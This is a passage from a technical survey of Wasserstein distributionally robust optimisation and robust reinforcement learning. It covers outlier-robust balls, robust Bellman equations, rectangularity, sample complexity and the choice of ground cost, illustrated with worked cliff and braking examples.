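More information worked better in this case. Liu and colleagues found that the relation changed most for college-educated people in jobs such as management and education. They suspected that language was a factor, and adding English proficiency to the data reduced the fall in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature did not noticeably help in South Dakota. They also simulated collecting 250 records from Puerto Rico and found that choosing them from the groups with the largest changes helped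 more than choosing them at random.

The DRO methods had no information about the target. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings on target data, both DRO and tree-based methods improved substantially, so the result supports collecting target data as much as it supports DRO. If no target data exist, *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* suggests splitting the available data by properties such as how informative the features are about the label. It finds that such splits often give more realistic tests than random ones.

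A second defence of robust methods is that software has held them back. *DRO* (2025), which introduces a Python library of that name, argues that existing tools are often limited to one kind of ambiguity set and that the strengths of robust methods are not yet fully realised in practice. The library offers 79 combinations of models and ambiguity sets, including Wasserstein balls. This makes fair comparisons easier, but it is not evidence that robust training would perform better in them.

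Excessive caution is a separate problem that arises even when the ball contains the new distribution. As the slope example showed, protecting against a shift that never happens makes the model less accurate. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* measures this loss of accuracy in simulations of choosing where to run an experiment so that its results carry over to another population. It compares Wasserstein DRO with a method by Olea and colleagues. The table gives the average absolute bias, in test-score points.

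| Size of shift | Wasserstein DRO | Olea and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 2.21 | 6.95 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 8.97 |

Here robustness reduces performance only slightly when there is no shift and improves it a great deal when there is one. However, the simulation gave the robust method the correct direction of the shift. The paper calls this a structural advantage and recommends tests in which the assumed direction is wrong.

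### Corrupted training data

The ball is centred on the training data, so errors in those data move its centre. Suppose that 1% of a hospital's records give the age of a 60-year-old in days instead of years. Each of these ages is wrong by 21,840, so correcting them changes the ages by an average of about 218 years across all records. A $W_1$ ball around the recorded ages would need a radius of about that size to contain the correct ones, and a ball that large is useless for any other purpose.

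The opponent also concentrates its budget on bad records. In robust linear regression, the worst case moves each input a distance proportional to its residual. If one record in 100 has a residual 50 times as large as the others because of an error, it takes up 96% of the budget, and the fitted model mostly guards against changes to that one bad record. Nietert and colleagues show that in some simple regression problems, corruption can make the excess loss of standard Wasserstein DRO arbitrarily large.

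They replace the Wasserstein distance with one that ignores a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability:

$$W_p^\varepsilon(P, Q) = \inf \left\{ W_p(P', Q) : \mathrm{TV}(P', P) \le \varepsilon \right\},$$

where TV is the total variation distance. It equals the cost of matching the two distributions after removing the share $\varepsilon$ that is most expensive to move. In the hospital example, with $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the wrong ages no longer add anything to the distance.

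This ball alone would be too large, because the opponent could put a share $\varepsilon$ of probability anywhere. Nietert and colleagues therefore also limit the spread of the distributions in the ambiguity set. In the version they solve by computer, the average squared distance from a central point $z_0$ must be at most $\sigma^2$. They estimate $z_0$ with a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values of each feature before averaging.

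The dual problem has the form

$$\inf_{\lambda_1, \lambda_2 \ge 0} \left\{ \lambda_1\sigma^2 + \lambda_2 r^p + \mathrm{CVaR}\!\left[ \sup_{y} \left\{ \ell(y) - \lambda_1 \lVert y - z_0 \rVert^2 - \lambda_2 \lVert y - Z \rVert^p \right\} \right] \right\},$$

where CVaR is the average over the highest share $1 - \varepsilon$ of the values. The opponent chooses which records to discard, and would like to keep the outliers because their losses are high. But a distant outlier incurs the $\lambda_1$ penalty if it stays where it is and the $\lambda_2$ penalty if it moves back. When these penalties exceed its extra loss, it falls into the discarded share. If the loss is a maximum of finitely many concave functions, the problem becomes a finite convex programme.

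For data in $d$ dimensions whose variance is at most 1 in every direction, the excess loss under a $W_1$ radius of $r$ is at most a constant times

$$L^*\left(r + \sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}\right).$$

In general, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With 1% corruption in 100 dimensions, the second term is 1, as large as the spread of the data in any one direction. If the best model's loss depends on only $k$ linear combinations of the features, a variant of the method replaces $d$ with $k$, which reduces the term to 0.1 when $k = 1$.

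Nietert and colleagues test the method on simulated data. In one regression experiment, they corrupt 10% of the records by multiplying the inputs by 8 and the labels by −64, and they also shift all the labels slightly. The outlier-robust method achieves a low excess loss when the assumed corrupted share is 10% or 20%, but not when it is zero. Filtering the data first and then using an ordinary Wasserstein ball gives much worse results in their tests.

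These experiments favour the new method because Nietert and colleagues chose the corruption so that it could make standard Wasserstein DRO fail arbitrarily badly, and they did not test the new method on natural shifts. To match the theoretical bound, the analyst also has to know roughly how large the small perturbations are, and either the corrupted share or the spread of the clean data. With only upper limits on these quantities, the guarantee is weaker.

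The method also can't distinguish mistakes from rare but genuine cases. If 1% of patients have an unusual disease and their scans look very different from the rest, setting $\varepsilon = 1\%$ lets the ambiguity set leave these patients out entirely. The fitted model may then do badly on them, so someone has to check the unusual records before choosing $\varepsilon$.

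## Robust decisions when the dynamics may shift

An agent that acts over many steps often learns in one environment, such as a simulator, and works in another. Its baseline is then a transition law, which may differ from the true law in every state.

### Transition balls and the robust Bellman equation

A transition ball is a transport ball around the distribution of the next state. For each state $s$ and action $a$,

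$$\mathcal{B}_{s,a} = \{\, q : T_c(p(\cdot \mid s, a),\, q) \le \delta \,\}.$$

The ground cost now compares two possible next states. The radius can differ from one pair to another, or follow the agent's evidence.

In an ordinary decision process, the best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation: the value of a state is the highest sum, over actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted expected value of the next state. The robust version replaces that expectation with the lowest one in the transition ball:

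$$V(s) = \max_a \left\{ R(s, a) + \gamma \inf_{q \in \mathcal{B}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_q[V(s')] \right\}.$$

Value iteration solves this equation. It starts with any guess for $V$, computes the right side for every state, uses the result as the new guess and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ about 690 rounds are enough to reduce it by a factor of 1,000.

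Every round requires a worst case over infinitely many distributions for each state and action. Blanchet and Murthy's duality, applied to $-V$, reduces each of these to a search over one number:

$$\inf_{q \in \mathcal{B}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_q[V(s')] = \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s, a)}\!\left[ \min_y \left\{ V(y) + \lambda c(s', y) \right\} \right] - \lambda\delta \right\}.$$

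If all values lie between 0 and $B$, the search can stop at $\lambda = B/\delta$, because beyond that point the expression in braces is negative, and $\lambda = 0$ already gives at least 0. *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) includes this limit in its version of the formula.

Suppose the next state can be one of three positions on a line. A cliff at position 0 has value 0, state A at position 2 has value 10, and state B at position 10 has value 9.5. One action leads to A with certainty and the other to B. Both earn the same immediate reward, so an ordinary planner chooses A.

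Now let the ground cost be distance along the line and the radius 0.2. The cliff is 2 away from A, so the opponent can move 0.1 of the probability to it, which lowers A's expected value to 9.0. The cliff is 10 away from B, so the opponent can move only 0.02 of the probability, which lowers B's expected value to 9.31. The robust agent therefore chooses B.

The dual gives the same figures. For the action that leads to A, it is

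$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \min(10,\ 2\lambda,\ 9.5 + 8\lambda) - 0.2\lambda \right\} = 9.0,$$

with the maximum at $\lambda = 5$. For the action that leads to B, the maximum is at $\lambda = 0.95$. These multipliers are the rates at which the two values fall as the radius grows, so the agent switches from A to B at a radius of $0.5/(5 - 0.95) \approx 0.12$.

Neither of the simpler tools, the Lipschitz bound and the KL ball, would change the decision. The steepest slope of the value function is 5, between the cliff and A, so the Lipschitz bound subtracts $5 \times 0.2 = 1.0$ from the value of both actions, and A still ranks higher. Each action has a single possible next state under the baseline, so a KL ball of any finite radius contains only the baseline.

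### How one-step errors grow

The values of the next states were given in the cliff example, but in a real problem they also depend on the transition law. Let $p$ and $q$ be two transition laws that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in $W_1$ for every state and action. Let $V_p$ and $V_q$ be the values of the same policy under each, and suppose that $V_p$ is $L$-Lipschitz. The immediate rewards cancel, so only the expected values of the next state can differ:

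$$\mathbb{E}_q[V_q] - \mathbb{E}_p[V_p] = \mathbb{E}_q[V_q - V_p] + \left( \mathbb{E}_q[V_p] - \mathbb{E}_p[V_p] \right).$$

If $D$ is the largest difference between $V_p$ and $V_q$ in any state, the first term is at most $D$. The second is at most $L\varepsilon$ by the Lipschitz bound. After discounting, $D \le \gamma(D + L\varepsilon)$, and therefore

$$D \le \frac{\gamma L \varepsilon}{1 - \gamma}.$$

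If the optimal value function under $p$ is $L$-Lipschitz, an agent that runs the best policy for $p$ in an environment governed by $q$ therefore loses at most twice this amount compared with the best policy for $q$. Zhu and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by Asadi and colleagues with relating one-step Wasserstein error to value error.

Suppose a robot arm's value changes by at most $L = 2$ per centimetre, and its simulator misplaces the next position by 0.05 cm. The bound is 0.9 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 9.9 at $\gamma = 0.99$. But $L$ usually grows with the horizon as well. If the expected reward changes by at most $L_R$ per centimetre, and one step under the policy multiplies the distance between two starting positions by at most $K$, then $L \le L_R/(1 - \gamma K)$ whenever $\gamma K < 1$.

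Suppose $L_R = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the policy never corrects a displacement, then $K = 1$, $L$ can reach 10, and the bound is 49.5. If it halves every displacement at each step, then $K = 0.5$, $L$ is about 0.2, and the bound is about 1. The loss equals the 49.5 bound if the arm drifts 0.05 cm further from its target at every step while the simulator holds it still, as long as the reward keeps falling at the same rate. Feedback that corrects displacements can therefore matter more than a better simulator.

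The bound can also be far too high, especially when a disaster can happen only once. Imagine a guard who earns 1 per step while standing 10 metres from a cliff and nothing after falling. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the baseline value is 100, so $L = 10$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the bound is 198, nearly twice what the guard has to lose. The robust Bellman equation lets the opponent push the guard over with a probability of 2% per step:

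$$V = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.98\, V,$$

which gives $V \approx 33.6$. If the guard stands 2 metres from the cliff, the probability is 10% per step and the value is about 9.2. A radius that costs 2% of the value in one step costs two-thirds of it over the whole horizon. An analyst who sets the radius one step at a time should check its long-run effect before relying on the policy.

### Separate and shared budgets

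The robust Bellman equation treats each state-action pair separately, so the opponent can use the full radius at every one of them. Researchers call this SA-rectangularity. Under S-rectangularity, the opponent still has a separate budget for each state but must divide it among the actions available there. Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use the following form, written here for $W_1$ and a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$:

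$$\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} W_1\big(q_{s,a},\, p_{s,a}\big) \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\delta,$$

where $p_{s,a}$ and $q_{s,a}$ are the baseline and shifted distributions of the next state.

In the cliff example, the total budget is then 0.4. The opponent knows the agent's policy but must divide the budget before the agent draws an action, so the agent can gain by randomising. If the agent takes the action to A with probability $\phi$, each unit of budget spent on that action lowers the expected value by $5\phi$, and each unit spent on the other action lowers it by $0.95(1 - \phi)$. The agent does best when these two reductions are equal, at $\phi \approx 0.16$.

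| Opponent's budget | Agent's best policy | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for each action | Always B | 9.31 |
| 0.4 shared between the actions | A 16% of the time, B 84% | 9.26 |
| 0.4 for each action | Always B | 9.12 |

A shared budget is less conservative than letting the opponent use the full 0.4 on each action, but more conservative than two separate budgets of 0.2, because it allows all the shifts they allow and others. Whether S-rectangularity reduces conservatism therefore depends on how the analyst scales the radius.

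The randomised policy may also be hard to use. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (November 2026), Grand-Clément points out that a doctor may find it difficult to justify choosing a treatment with a random number generator. SA-rectangular problems, by contrast, always have an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state.

Both assumptions let the opponent choose a new shift in every state, even when the real shifts have a common cause. Suppose a drone crosses two stretches of open ground. A west wind lowers its reward by 10 on the first stretch and has no effect on the second, and an east wind does the reverse. A steady wind from either direction lowers the total reward by 10, but a rectangular opponent can switch from west to east between the stretches and lower it by 20. The guard faces the same problem, since the opponent pushes towards the cliff at every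 step.

Rectangularity is popular because it makes the problem solvable one state at a time. With arbitrary links between states, finding the best policy is NP-hard in general. Grand-Clément also covers compromises, including the "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice" set, which limits how many states can have dynamics that differ from the baseline. If engineers can identify a common cause of the shifts across states, they can rule out impossible combinations more directly by restricting the opponent to simulators in which the wind or friction coefficient is the same in every state.

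### Distributions over transition laws

In a robust decision process, an opponent chooses the transition law, whereas in a distributionally robust one, the opponent chooses a probability distribution from which the law is drawn. Yang (2017), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, studies the distributionally robust case, with new transition probabilities and rewards drawn at every visit to a state.

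Suppose the probability that a robot slips is either 10% or 30%, with equal chance. If the environment draws this probability afresh at every step, the robot slips 20% of the time, just as it would with a fixed probability of 20%. If the opponent can shift the distribution of slip probabilities by 0.05 in $W_1$, it can raise the mean to 25%. An opponent who picks a single slip probability between 15% and 25% produces the same worst case.

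The expected value of the next state is linear in the transition probabilities, so only their mean matters. An analyst can therefore replace each distribution in the ambiguity set with its mean and solve an ordinary robust decision process. Grand-Clément states this equivalence as a theorem. The argument fails if the environment draws the slip probability once and keeps it, because the robot can learn about it from its early slips.

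Despite the equivalence, the two kinds of ball are not interchangeable, because Yang's ground cost compares vectors of probabilities and rewards rather than the positions of next states. In the cliff example, moving 10% of the probability from A to the cliff changes the probability vector by the same amount as moving 10% from B to the cliff, even though B is five times as far from the cliff. In a transition ball over next states, these two errors differ in size, which is why the robust agent chose B.

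### Exact methods for small problems

Yang starts from a finite sample of $N$ possible parameter vectors and uses duality to turn each Bellman update into a concave maximisation over the action probabilities and the multiplier $\lambda$ together. Evaluating the objective requires solving $N$ smaller convex problems, which can run in parallel.

Yang tests the method on a simulated air conditioner that is either on or off. The states are 21 indoor temperatures from 18 °C to 23 °C, and the controller acts every five minutes for about an hour. Both the occupants' effect on the temperature and how much they value comfort relative to energy are uncertain. An ordinary policy's worst-case reward is 21% lower than the robust policy's. The robust policy was certain to do better on this measure because it maximises the worst-case reward. The test shows how much better it does, but not that the ball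 contains the ways real occupants differ from the model.

Yang also uses the optimal multiplier to trace the effect of the radius without repeatedly solving the problem. For a fixed metric and radius, raising the order $p$ can only shrink the ball or leave it unchanged, because $W_p$ never decreases as $p$ rises. Yang's statement that a higher order also enlarges the ball is therefore wrong in this case.

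Value iteration has to solve such a problem for every state in every round, and two later papers reduce the work. In 2021, Grand-Clément and Kroer introduced algorithms in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDP* that take quick gradient-like steps instead of solving each problem fully. The paper gives a running time that grows as $N A^{2.5} S^{3.5} \epsilon^{-1.5}$ for $S$ states, $A$ actions and accuracy $\epsilon$, apart from logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of states still multiplies the time by about 11. In 2023, Yu and colleagues split each update into smaller problems in *Fast Bellman Updates for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs*. These methods suit problems whose states fit in a table, but not a robot with dozens of continuous joint angles and speeds.

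### An average limit on a simulator

Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, train neural-network policies for simulated robots. They describe the simulator by a vector $\phi$ of physical parameters, such as friction and the density of each body part, with baseline $\phi_0$. With continuous states, a separate limit for every state-action pair would mean infinitely many constraints. They limit the average instead:

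$$\mathbb{E}_{(s, a)}\!\left[ W_2^2\big( p_\phi(\cdot \mid s, a),\ p_{\phi_0}(\cdot \mid s, a) \big) \right] \le \epsilon,$$

where the pairs come from a policy that acts at random. The left side is zero at $\phi_0$, which is also its minimum, so for small changes it is approximately quadratic in $\phi - \phi_0$. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the policy fixed, try random changes to $\phi$ to estimate which direction lowers the return, and move $\phi$ that way within the limit.
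2. Run the policy in this worse simulator and improve it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning method.

The first adjustable simulator was a neural network, but it produced impossible physics, such as a pole whose angle changed while its angular speed stayed at zero. Adjusting physical parameters instead rules this out. It also keeps friction the same in every state, whereas a rectangular opponent can choose mismatched winds for different states.

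Abdullah and colleagues varied two parameters of the Hopper, a one-legged robot, during training, then tested the policy on 1,000 simulators in which all 11 parameters varied. Most returns were around 3,000, compared with around 1,000 for ordinary PPO. On the HalfCheetah, a running robot with 21 parameters, most returns were around 4,500, while PPO's were spread almost evenly. When only one parameter changed, the method also beat two earlier robust methods, although on the more complex robots it lost some performance near the baseline.

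The tests with many parameters compare the method only with PPO, which is not designed for robustness. A natural alternative is to train on many randomly chosen simulators. Abdullah and colleagues argue that random sampling becomes inefficient when there are many parameters, but they could not run the version they had in mind because its code was not available. The results are therefore stronger evidence for training on varied dynamics than for the Wasserstein constraint.

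Averaging also weakens the guarantee. If the random policy spends 0.1% of its steps near a cliff, a limit of 0.01 on the average squared distance still allows an average of 10 there. A robot that acts at random soon falls over, so the average may give little weight to the states a skilled policy reaches. The physical parameters prevent the most arbitrary shifts, but the radius no longer limits the error in any particular state.

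### Perturbed next states

Changing a simulator's parameters is impossible when the training data come from a real machine. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, collect data in one ordinary environment and alter the recorded next states afterwards. They replace the worst case over a transition ball with

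$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}\left[ V(g(s')) \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[ c(s', g(s')) \right] \le \delta,$$

where the function $g$ moves each next state $s'$ to a worse one. Neural networks learn these perturbations, which affect only the estimates of long-run reward and cost. The robot never has to experience them.

Queeney and colleagues' theorem equates this minimum with the worst case over the ball, but the cliff example shows that its stated assumptions do not guarantee this equality. The first action always leads to A, so $g$ must move all of the probability or none of it. Moving it all to the cliff has a transport cost of 2, ten times the radius, so $g$ leaves it at A and the minimum is 10 instead of 9.0. The true worst case splits the probability, because staying at A and moving to the cliff tie at $\lambda = 5$. Many physics simulators are deterministic, so this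 situation is common. In such cases the perturbations can protect against small errors everywhere but not against a small chance of a large one.

In practice, Queeney and colleagues apply the limit to the average over all stored transitions, as Abdullah and colleagues do over randomly visited state-action pairs. The network can then allow larger errors on the most damaging transitions, but the limit no longer defines a separate ball for each state and action.

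The experiments test the method on five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking and running with two-legged and four-legged robots. Each task lasts 1,000 steps, and the safety limit allows an expected 100 unsafe steps. Training lasts a million steps and uses five random seeds. The perturbations change each coordinate's movement by about 2% on average. The table shows reward and cost in test environments with altered dynamics, relative to ordinary safe reinforcement learning, which satisfies the safety limit only in the training environment.

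| Method | Met the safety limit | Reward | Cost | Extra requirement in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| Perturbed next states | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 | None |
| Adversary acts 10% of the time | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 | An adversary |
| Adversary acts 5% of the time | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 | An adversary |
| Varied simulators | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 | An adjustable simulator |
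| Varied simulators, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 | An adjustable simulator |
| Risk-averse model uncertainty | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 | None |

The stronger adversary is about as safe at test time, but it earns less reward and causes unsafe behaviour during training, which matters on a real machine. Varying the simulator earns the most reward, partly because it trains on half of the test environments, but it loses most of its safety advantage when the engineers vary the wrong parameter. The best argument for the perturbation method is that they don't have to guess which parameter will change. It still violates the safety limit in 13% of cases, and all of the evidence comes from simulation.

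### Policy gradients and actor–critic methods

A policy-gradient method adjusts the parameters of a policy in the direction that raises its expected return. An actor–critic method does the same using a second model, the critic, which estimates the policy's value. Robustness complicates both methods because the worst-case transition law can change when the policy does.

Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026) show in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* that if the worst-case law is unique, an algorithm can hold it fixed and compute an ordinary policy gradient under it. This works because a small change in the policy changes the opponent's choice of law only slightly, with no first-order effect on the value. The same reasoning justified holding the perturbed example fixed in adversarial training.

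If several laws are equally bad, the worst-case value can have a kink. In the shared-budget example, the value rises with $\phi$ at a rate of 0.88 until $\phi \approx 0.16$, then falls at a rate of 1.5 because the opponent switches its budget from one action to the other. For SA-rectangular Wasserstein balls, Hafsi and colleagues compute the slope in each direction separately. For finitely many states and actions, they also construct a policy-update method that never lowers the worst-case value. In their small test problems, its policies closely match those from exact robust dynamic programming.

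Huang and colleagues address continuous states and actions when the baseline is unknown. Their method fits a generative model of the transitions once, using previously collected data, then alternates between estimating the current policy's robust value and improving the policy. The bound on the final policy's robust return keeps the error in the fitted model separate from the radius. The paper reports no experiments, so how well the method works on a robot is an open question.

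Safety constraints make the problem harder. A standard approach adds each constraint to the objective with a weight and adjusts the weights during training. Without robustness, the best weights recover the best policy that satisfies the constraints. Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs*, explain that this can fail under robustness because one transition law may be worst for the main objective and another for a constraint, and the resulting set of achievable outcomes need not be convex. Their algorithm instead reduces the largest constraint violation, and improves the main objective when the constraints hold.

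### How much data robust learning needs

Theoretical guarantees give the number of sampled transitions needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best robust value. The table shows how this number depends on $\epsilon$, omitting constants and logarithms, and is taken from Satheesh and colleagues' comparison. A problem has slack if some policy satisfies every constraint by a positive margin.

| Robust problem | Samples | Increase for ten times the accuracy |
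|---|---|---|
| Discounted or average reward, no constraints | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | 100 times |
| With constraints and slack | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | 10,000 times |
| With constraints, no slack assumed | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | 1,000,000 times |

For comparison, the bound for constrained learning without robustness is $\epsilon^{-2}$. These are upper bounds for known algorithms, so they do not rule out a more efficient algorithm for constrained robust learning.

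Average-reward problems measure the long-run reward per step and suit systems that run indefinitely, such as a power grid. They are harder to analyse because no discount factor shrinks errors from one round to the next. Earlier guarantees therefore assumed that the system mixes well under every policy, so that it keeps returning to all of its states. Lu and colleagues' September 2026 result replaces this with a weaker condition called weak communication. The agent must be able to travel between any two states in some group, and under any policy it must eventually leave all other states for good.

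Their guarantee covers finite sets of states $\mathcal{S}$ and actions $\mathcal{A}$, separate and shared budgets, and both likelihood-based and Wasserstein balls. It assumes that the learner can sample the next state from any state and action it likes. Apart from logarithms, the number of samples needed to learn a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best is of order

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,H^2}{p_{\min}^2\,\epsilon^2}.$$

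Here $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the baseline. The span $H$ is roughly the largest difference in total reward between starting in a good state and starting in a bad one. Estimating the best average reward without finding a policy needs only one factor of $1/p_{\min}$.

With 100 states, 10 actions, $H = 10$, $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a hundred billion samples for a policy and a billion for the average reward. The probability of the rarest transition, $p_{\min}$, accounts for a factor of 10,000 in the policy figure. Earlier bounds for Wasserstein balls have no such factor, so it may come from the method of proof, though those bounds assume better mixing. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, the error shrinks as the inverse square root of the sample size, but the simulations do not test the dependence on $p_{\min}$.

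For Wasserstein balls, Lu and colleagues need no condition on how the baseline's states connect. With any positive radius, the opponent can move a little probability from any state to any other. It can therefore steer the system towards its worst region from any starting state, so the worst-case average reward is the same for all of them.

Long-run average reward can be a useless criterion when a disaster is permanent. At a radius of 0.2, the opponent pushes a guard who stands 10 metres from the cliff over the edge after 50 steps on average. A radius of 0.002 only delays this to 5,000 steps. The long-run average reward is zero in both cases, as it is for a guard who stands 2 metres away. The discounted value is still higher at the safer position, with 33.6 at 10 metres and 9.2 at 2 metres. For systems that can fail permanently, engineers should therefore use a discount factor or a finite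 horizon, or limit how often the opponent can act.

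## Choosing the cost for states and actions

In the cliff example, the robust agent chose state B over state A because B was at distance 10 from the cliff and A was at distance 2. Those distances were measured along a line, and a different ground cost could have reversed the choice. For scans or income records, the analyst only has to define a ground cost for changes in an input and its label. An agent that acts over time, however, produces several different distributions, so the analyst must first decide which to compare.

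### What the cost compares

| Distributions | Each point is | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Next states after one action | A state | Setting a transition ball, or judging a learned simulator |
| Actions in one state | An action | Keeping a new policy close to logged behaviour |
| Occupancy measures | A state-action pair | Comparing a learner's long-run behaviour with an expert's |
| Trajectories | A whole sequence of states and actions | Comparing behaviour when its order matters |

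Zhu and colleagues illustrate distances between actions with a robot arm whose log contains moves of 4 cm and 5 cm forward from a given position. A new policy that moves 4.5 cm forward is 0.5 cm from the nearest logged action, while one that moves 1 cm backward is 5 cm away. The KL divergence from the log is infinite for both policies.

Similar actions can produce very different occupancy measures. Two cars whose steering differs by a few degrees at a junction may end up on different roads. Two policies can also have the same occupancy measure even if they prescribe completely different actions in a state that neither ever reaches.

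### From occupancy measures to returns

The first section bounded the difference between one policy's returns in two environments. The same argument works for two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Let the ground cost $c$ be a metric on state-action pairs, and let the reward be $L$-Lipschitz under it. A policy's expected return $J$ is its average reward under the occupancy measure, divided by $1 - \gamma$. For any coupling $\Gamma$ of the two occupancy measures,

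$$
\begin{aligned}
|J(\pi) - J(\pi')| &= \frac{1}{1 - \gamma} \left| \mathbb{E}_\Gamma[R(s, a) - R(s', a')] \right| \\
&\le \frac{L}{1 - \gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_\Gamma[c((s, a), (s', a'))].
\end{aligned}
$$

The left side does not depend on $\Gamma$, so we can choose the cheapest coupling:

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi')| \le \frac{L}{1 - \gamma}\, W_1(\rho_\pi, \rho_{\pi'}).$$

This bound requires no smoothness assumption on the dynamics, because the occupancy measures already include the long-run effects of each action. For the same reason, an analyst can estimate the right side only by running or simulating both policies.

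As with a transport ball, only the relative prices matter, because doubling every cost doubles $W_1$ and halves $L$.

### Weighing states against actions

A simple cost for state-action pairs is the weighted sum

$$c\big((s, a), (s', a')\big) = d_S(s, s') + w\, d_A(a, a').$$

Suppose two automatic braking policies each spend half their time 20 metres behind the car ahead and half 30 metres behind it. The sensible policy brakes at 3 m/s² at 20 metres and at 1 m/s² at 30 metres, and the faulty policy does the reverse. A transport plan between their distributions can either keep the distances and change each braking rate by 2 m/s², or keep the braking rates and change each distance by 10 metres.

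With $w = 1$ and distances in metres, these plans cost 2 and 10, so changing the braking costs less. With distances in kilometres, they cost 2 and 0.01, so changing the distances costs less. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise normalising the units before combining coordinates. Here the standard deviations are 5 metres and 1 m/s², and dividing by them gives costs of $2w$ and 2, which are equal at $w = 1$. Normalising removes the effect of the units, but the analyst still has to decide how much a change of action should count.

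Suppose the reward changes by at most $L_S$ per unit of state distance and $L_A$ per unit of action distance. Then no weight gives a tighter occupancy bound than $w = L_A/L_S$. Under a cost with weight $w$, the reward's Lipschitz constant is the larger of $L_S$ and $L_A/w$. The product of this constant and the cost is always at least $L_S d_S + L_A d_A$, and equals it when $w = L_A/L_S$.

If the reward changes by at most 0.01 per metre and 0.1 per m/s², the best weight is $w = 10$, which gives $L = 0.01$. Changing the distances then has a transport cost of 10 and changing the braking has a transport cost of 20, so $W_1$ is the smaller of the two, 10. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns differ by at most $0.01 \times 10 / 0.1 = 1.0$. With $w = 1$, $L$ is 0.1 and $W_1$ is 2, so the bound doubles to 2.0.

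The cost may also need to weight state coordinates differently. In another of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a simulator misplaces a block that a two-fingered gripper has to pick up. The gripper can tolerate an error in one direction but misses the block if an error of the same size is in the perpendicular direction. Ordinary distance gives both errors the same cost. A Mahalanobis cost can weight them differently, but only if the engineer already knows which direction matters.

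### Forbidding changes of action

With a small set of actions, the analyst can make any change of action infinitely expensive. This cost turns the budget that Lu and colleagues share across actions into a single ordinary transport ball. Fix a state $s$. Draw an action uniformly from the set $\mathcal{A}$, then draw the next state from $p_{s,a}$, and treat the pair as one random outcome. Let the cost be

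$$c\big((a, x), (a', y)\big) = \begin{cases} d(x, y) & \text{if } a = a', \\ \infty & \text{if } a \ne a'. \end{cases}$$

Every plan with a finite cost moves next states only within the same action. Each action has probability $1/|\mathcal{A}|$, so the transport cost between the baseline pairs and the shifted pairs is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} W_1(q_{s,a}, p_{s,a}).$$

Keeping this at or below $\delta$ is the same as keeping the sum at or below $|\mathcal{A}|\delta$, which is the shared budget. The one-variable dual therefore applies to all the actions together. If the agent takes action $a$ with probability $\phi(a)$, it is

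$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{s,a}}\!\left[ \min_y \left\{ |\mathcal{A}|\,\phi(a) V(y) + \lambda d(x, y) \right\} \right] - \lambda\delta \right\}.$$

In the cliff example with $\delta = 0.2$, the best agent took the action to A about 16% of the time. Its expected value under the baseline is 9.58 and the optimal price is 1.60, so the worst case is $9.58 - 0.2 \times 1.60 = 9.26$, as before. With separate budgets, each action had its own price.

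An infinite action cost suits an opponent who can change what an action does but not which action the agent takes. It is a poor choice for comparing policies, because if one policy always brakes at 3.0 m/s² and another at 3.1 m/s², their occupancy measures are infinitely far apart.

### Distances along feasible paths

A path cost is the length of the shortest route the system can take from one state to another, or the shortest time it needs to get there. Unlike straight-line distance, it accounts for walls, one-way streets and joints that bend only one way.

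Suppose a fence surrounds A on three sides and opens only towards B. The shortest route from A to the cliff is now 10, while A is still 8 from B and B is still about 10 from the cliff. With a radius of 0.2, the opponent can move only 0.02 of the probability from A over the edge.

| Ground cost | From A to the cliff | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 9.0 | 9.31 | B |
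| Shortest route | 10 | 9.8 | 9.31 | A |

With the route cost, A is better at every radius below 10. The baseline, values and radius are the same in both rows, so the ground cost alone determines the decision.

The right row depends on the kind of error. The route cost is reasonable if the robot may skid or overshoot, because the fence will stop it. The straight-line cost is better if the simulator may have the robot's position wrong, because the robot could already be on the other side of the fence.

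A path cost need not be symmetric. If a boat drifts 100 metres downstream in one minute but needs five minutes to travel the same distance upstream, a hazard 300 metres downstream is 3 minutes away and one 300 metres upstream is 15 minutes away. Blanchet and Murthy's duality allows asymmetric costs, so the worst case can reflect the current.

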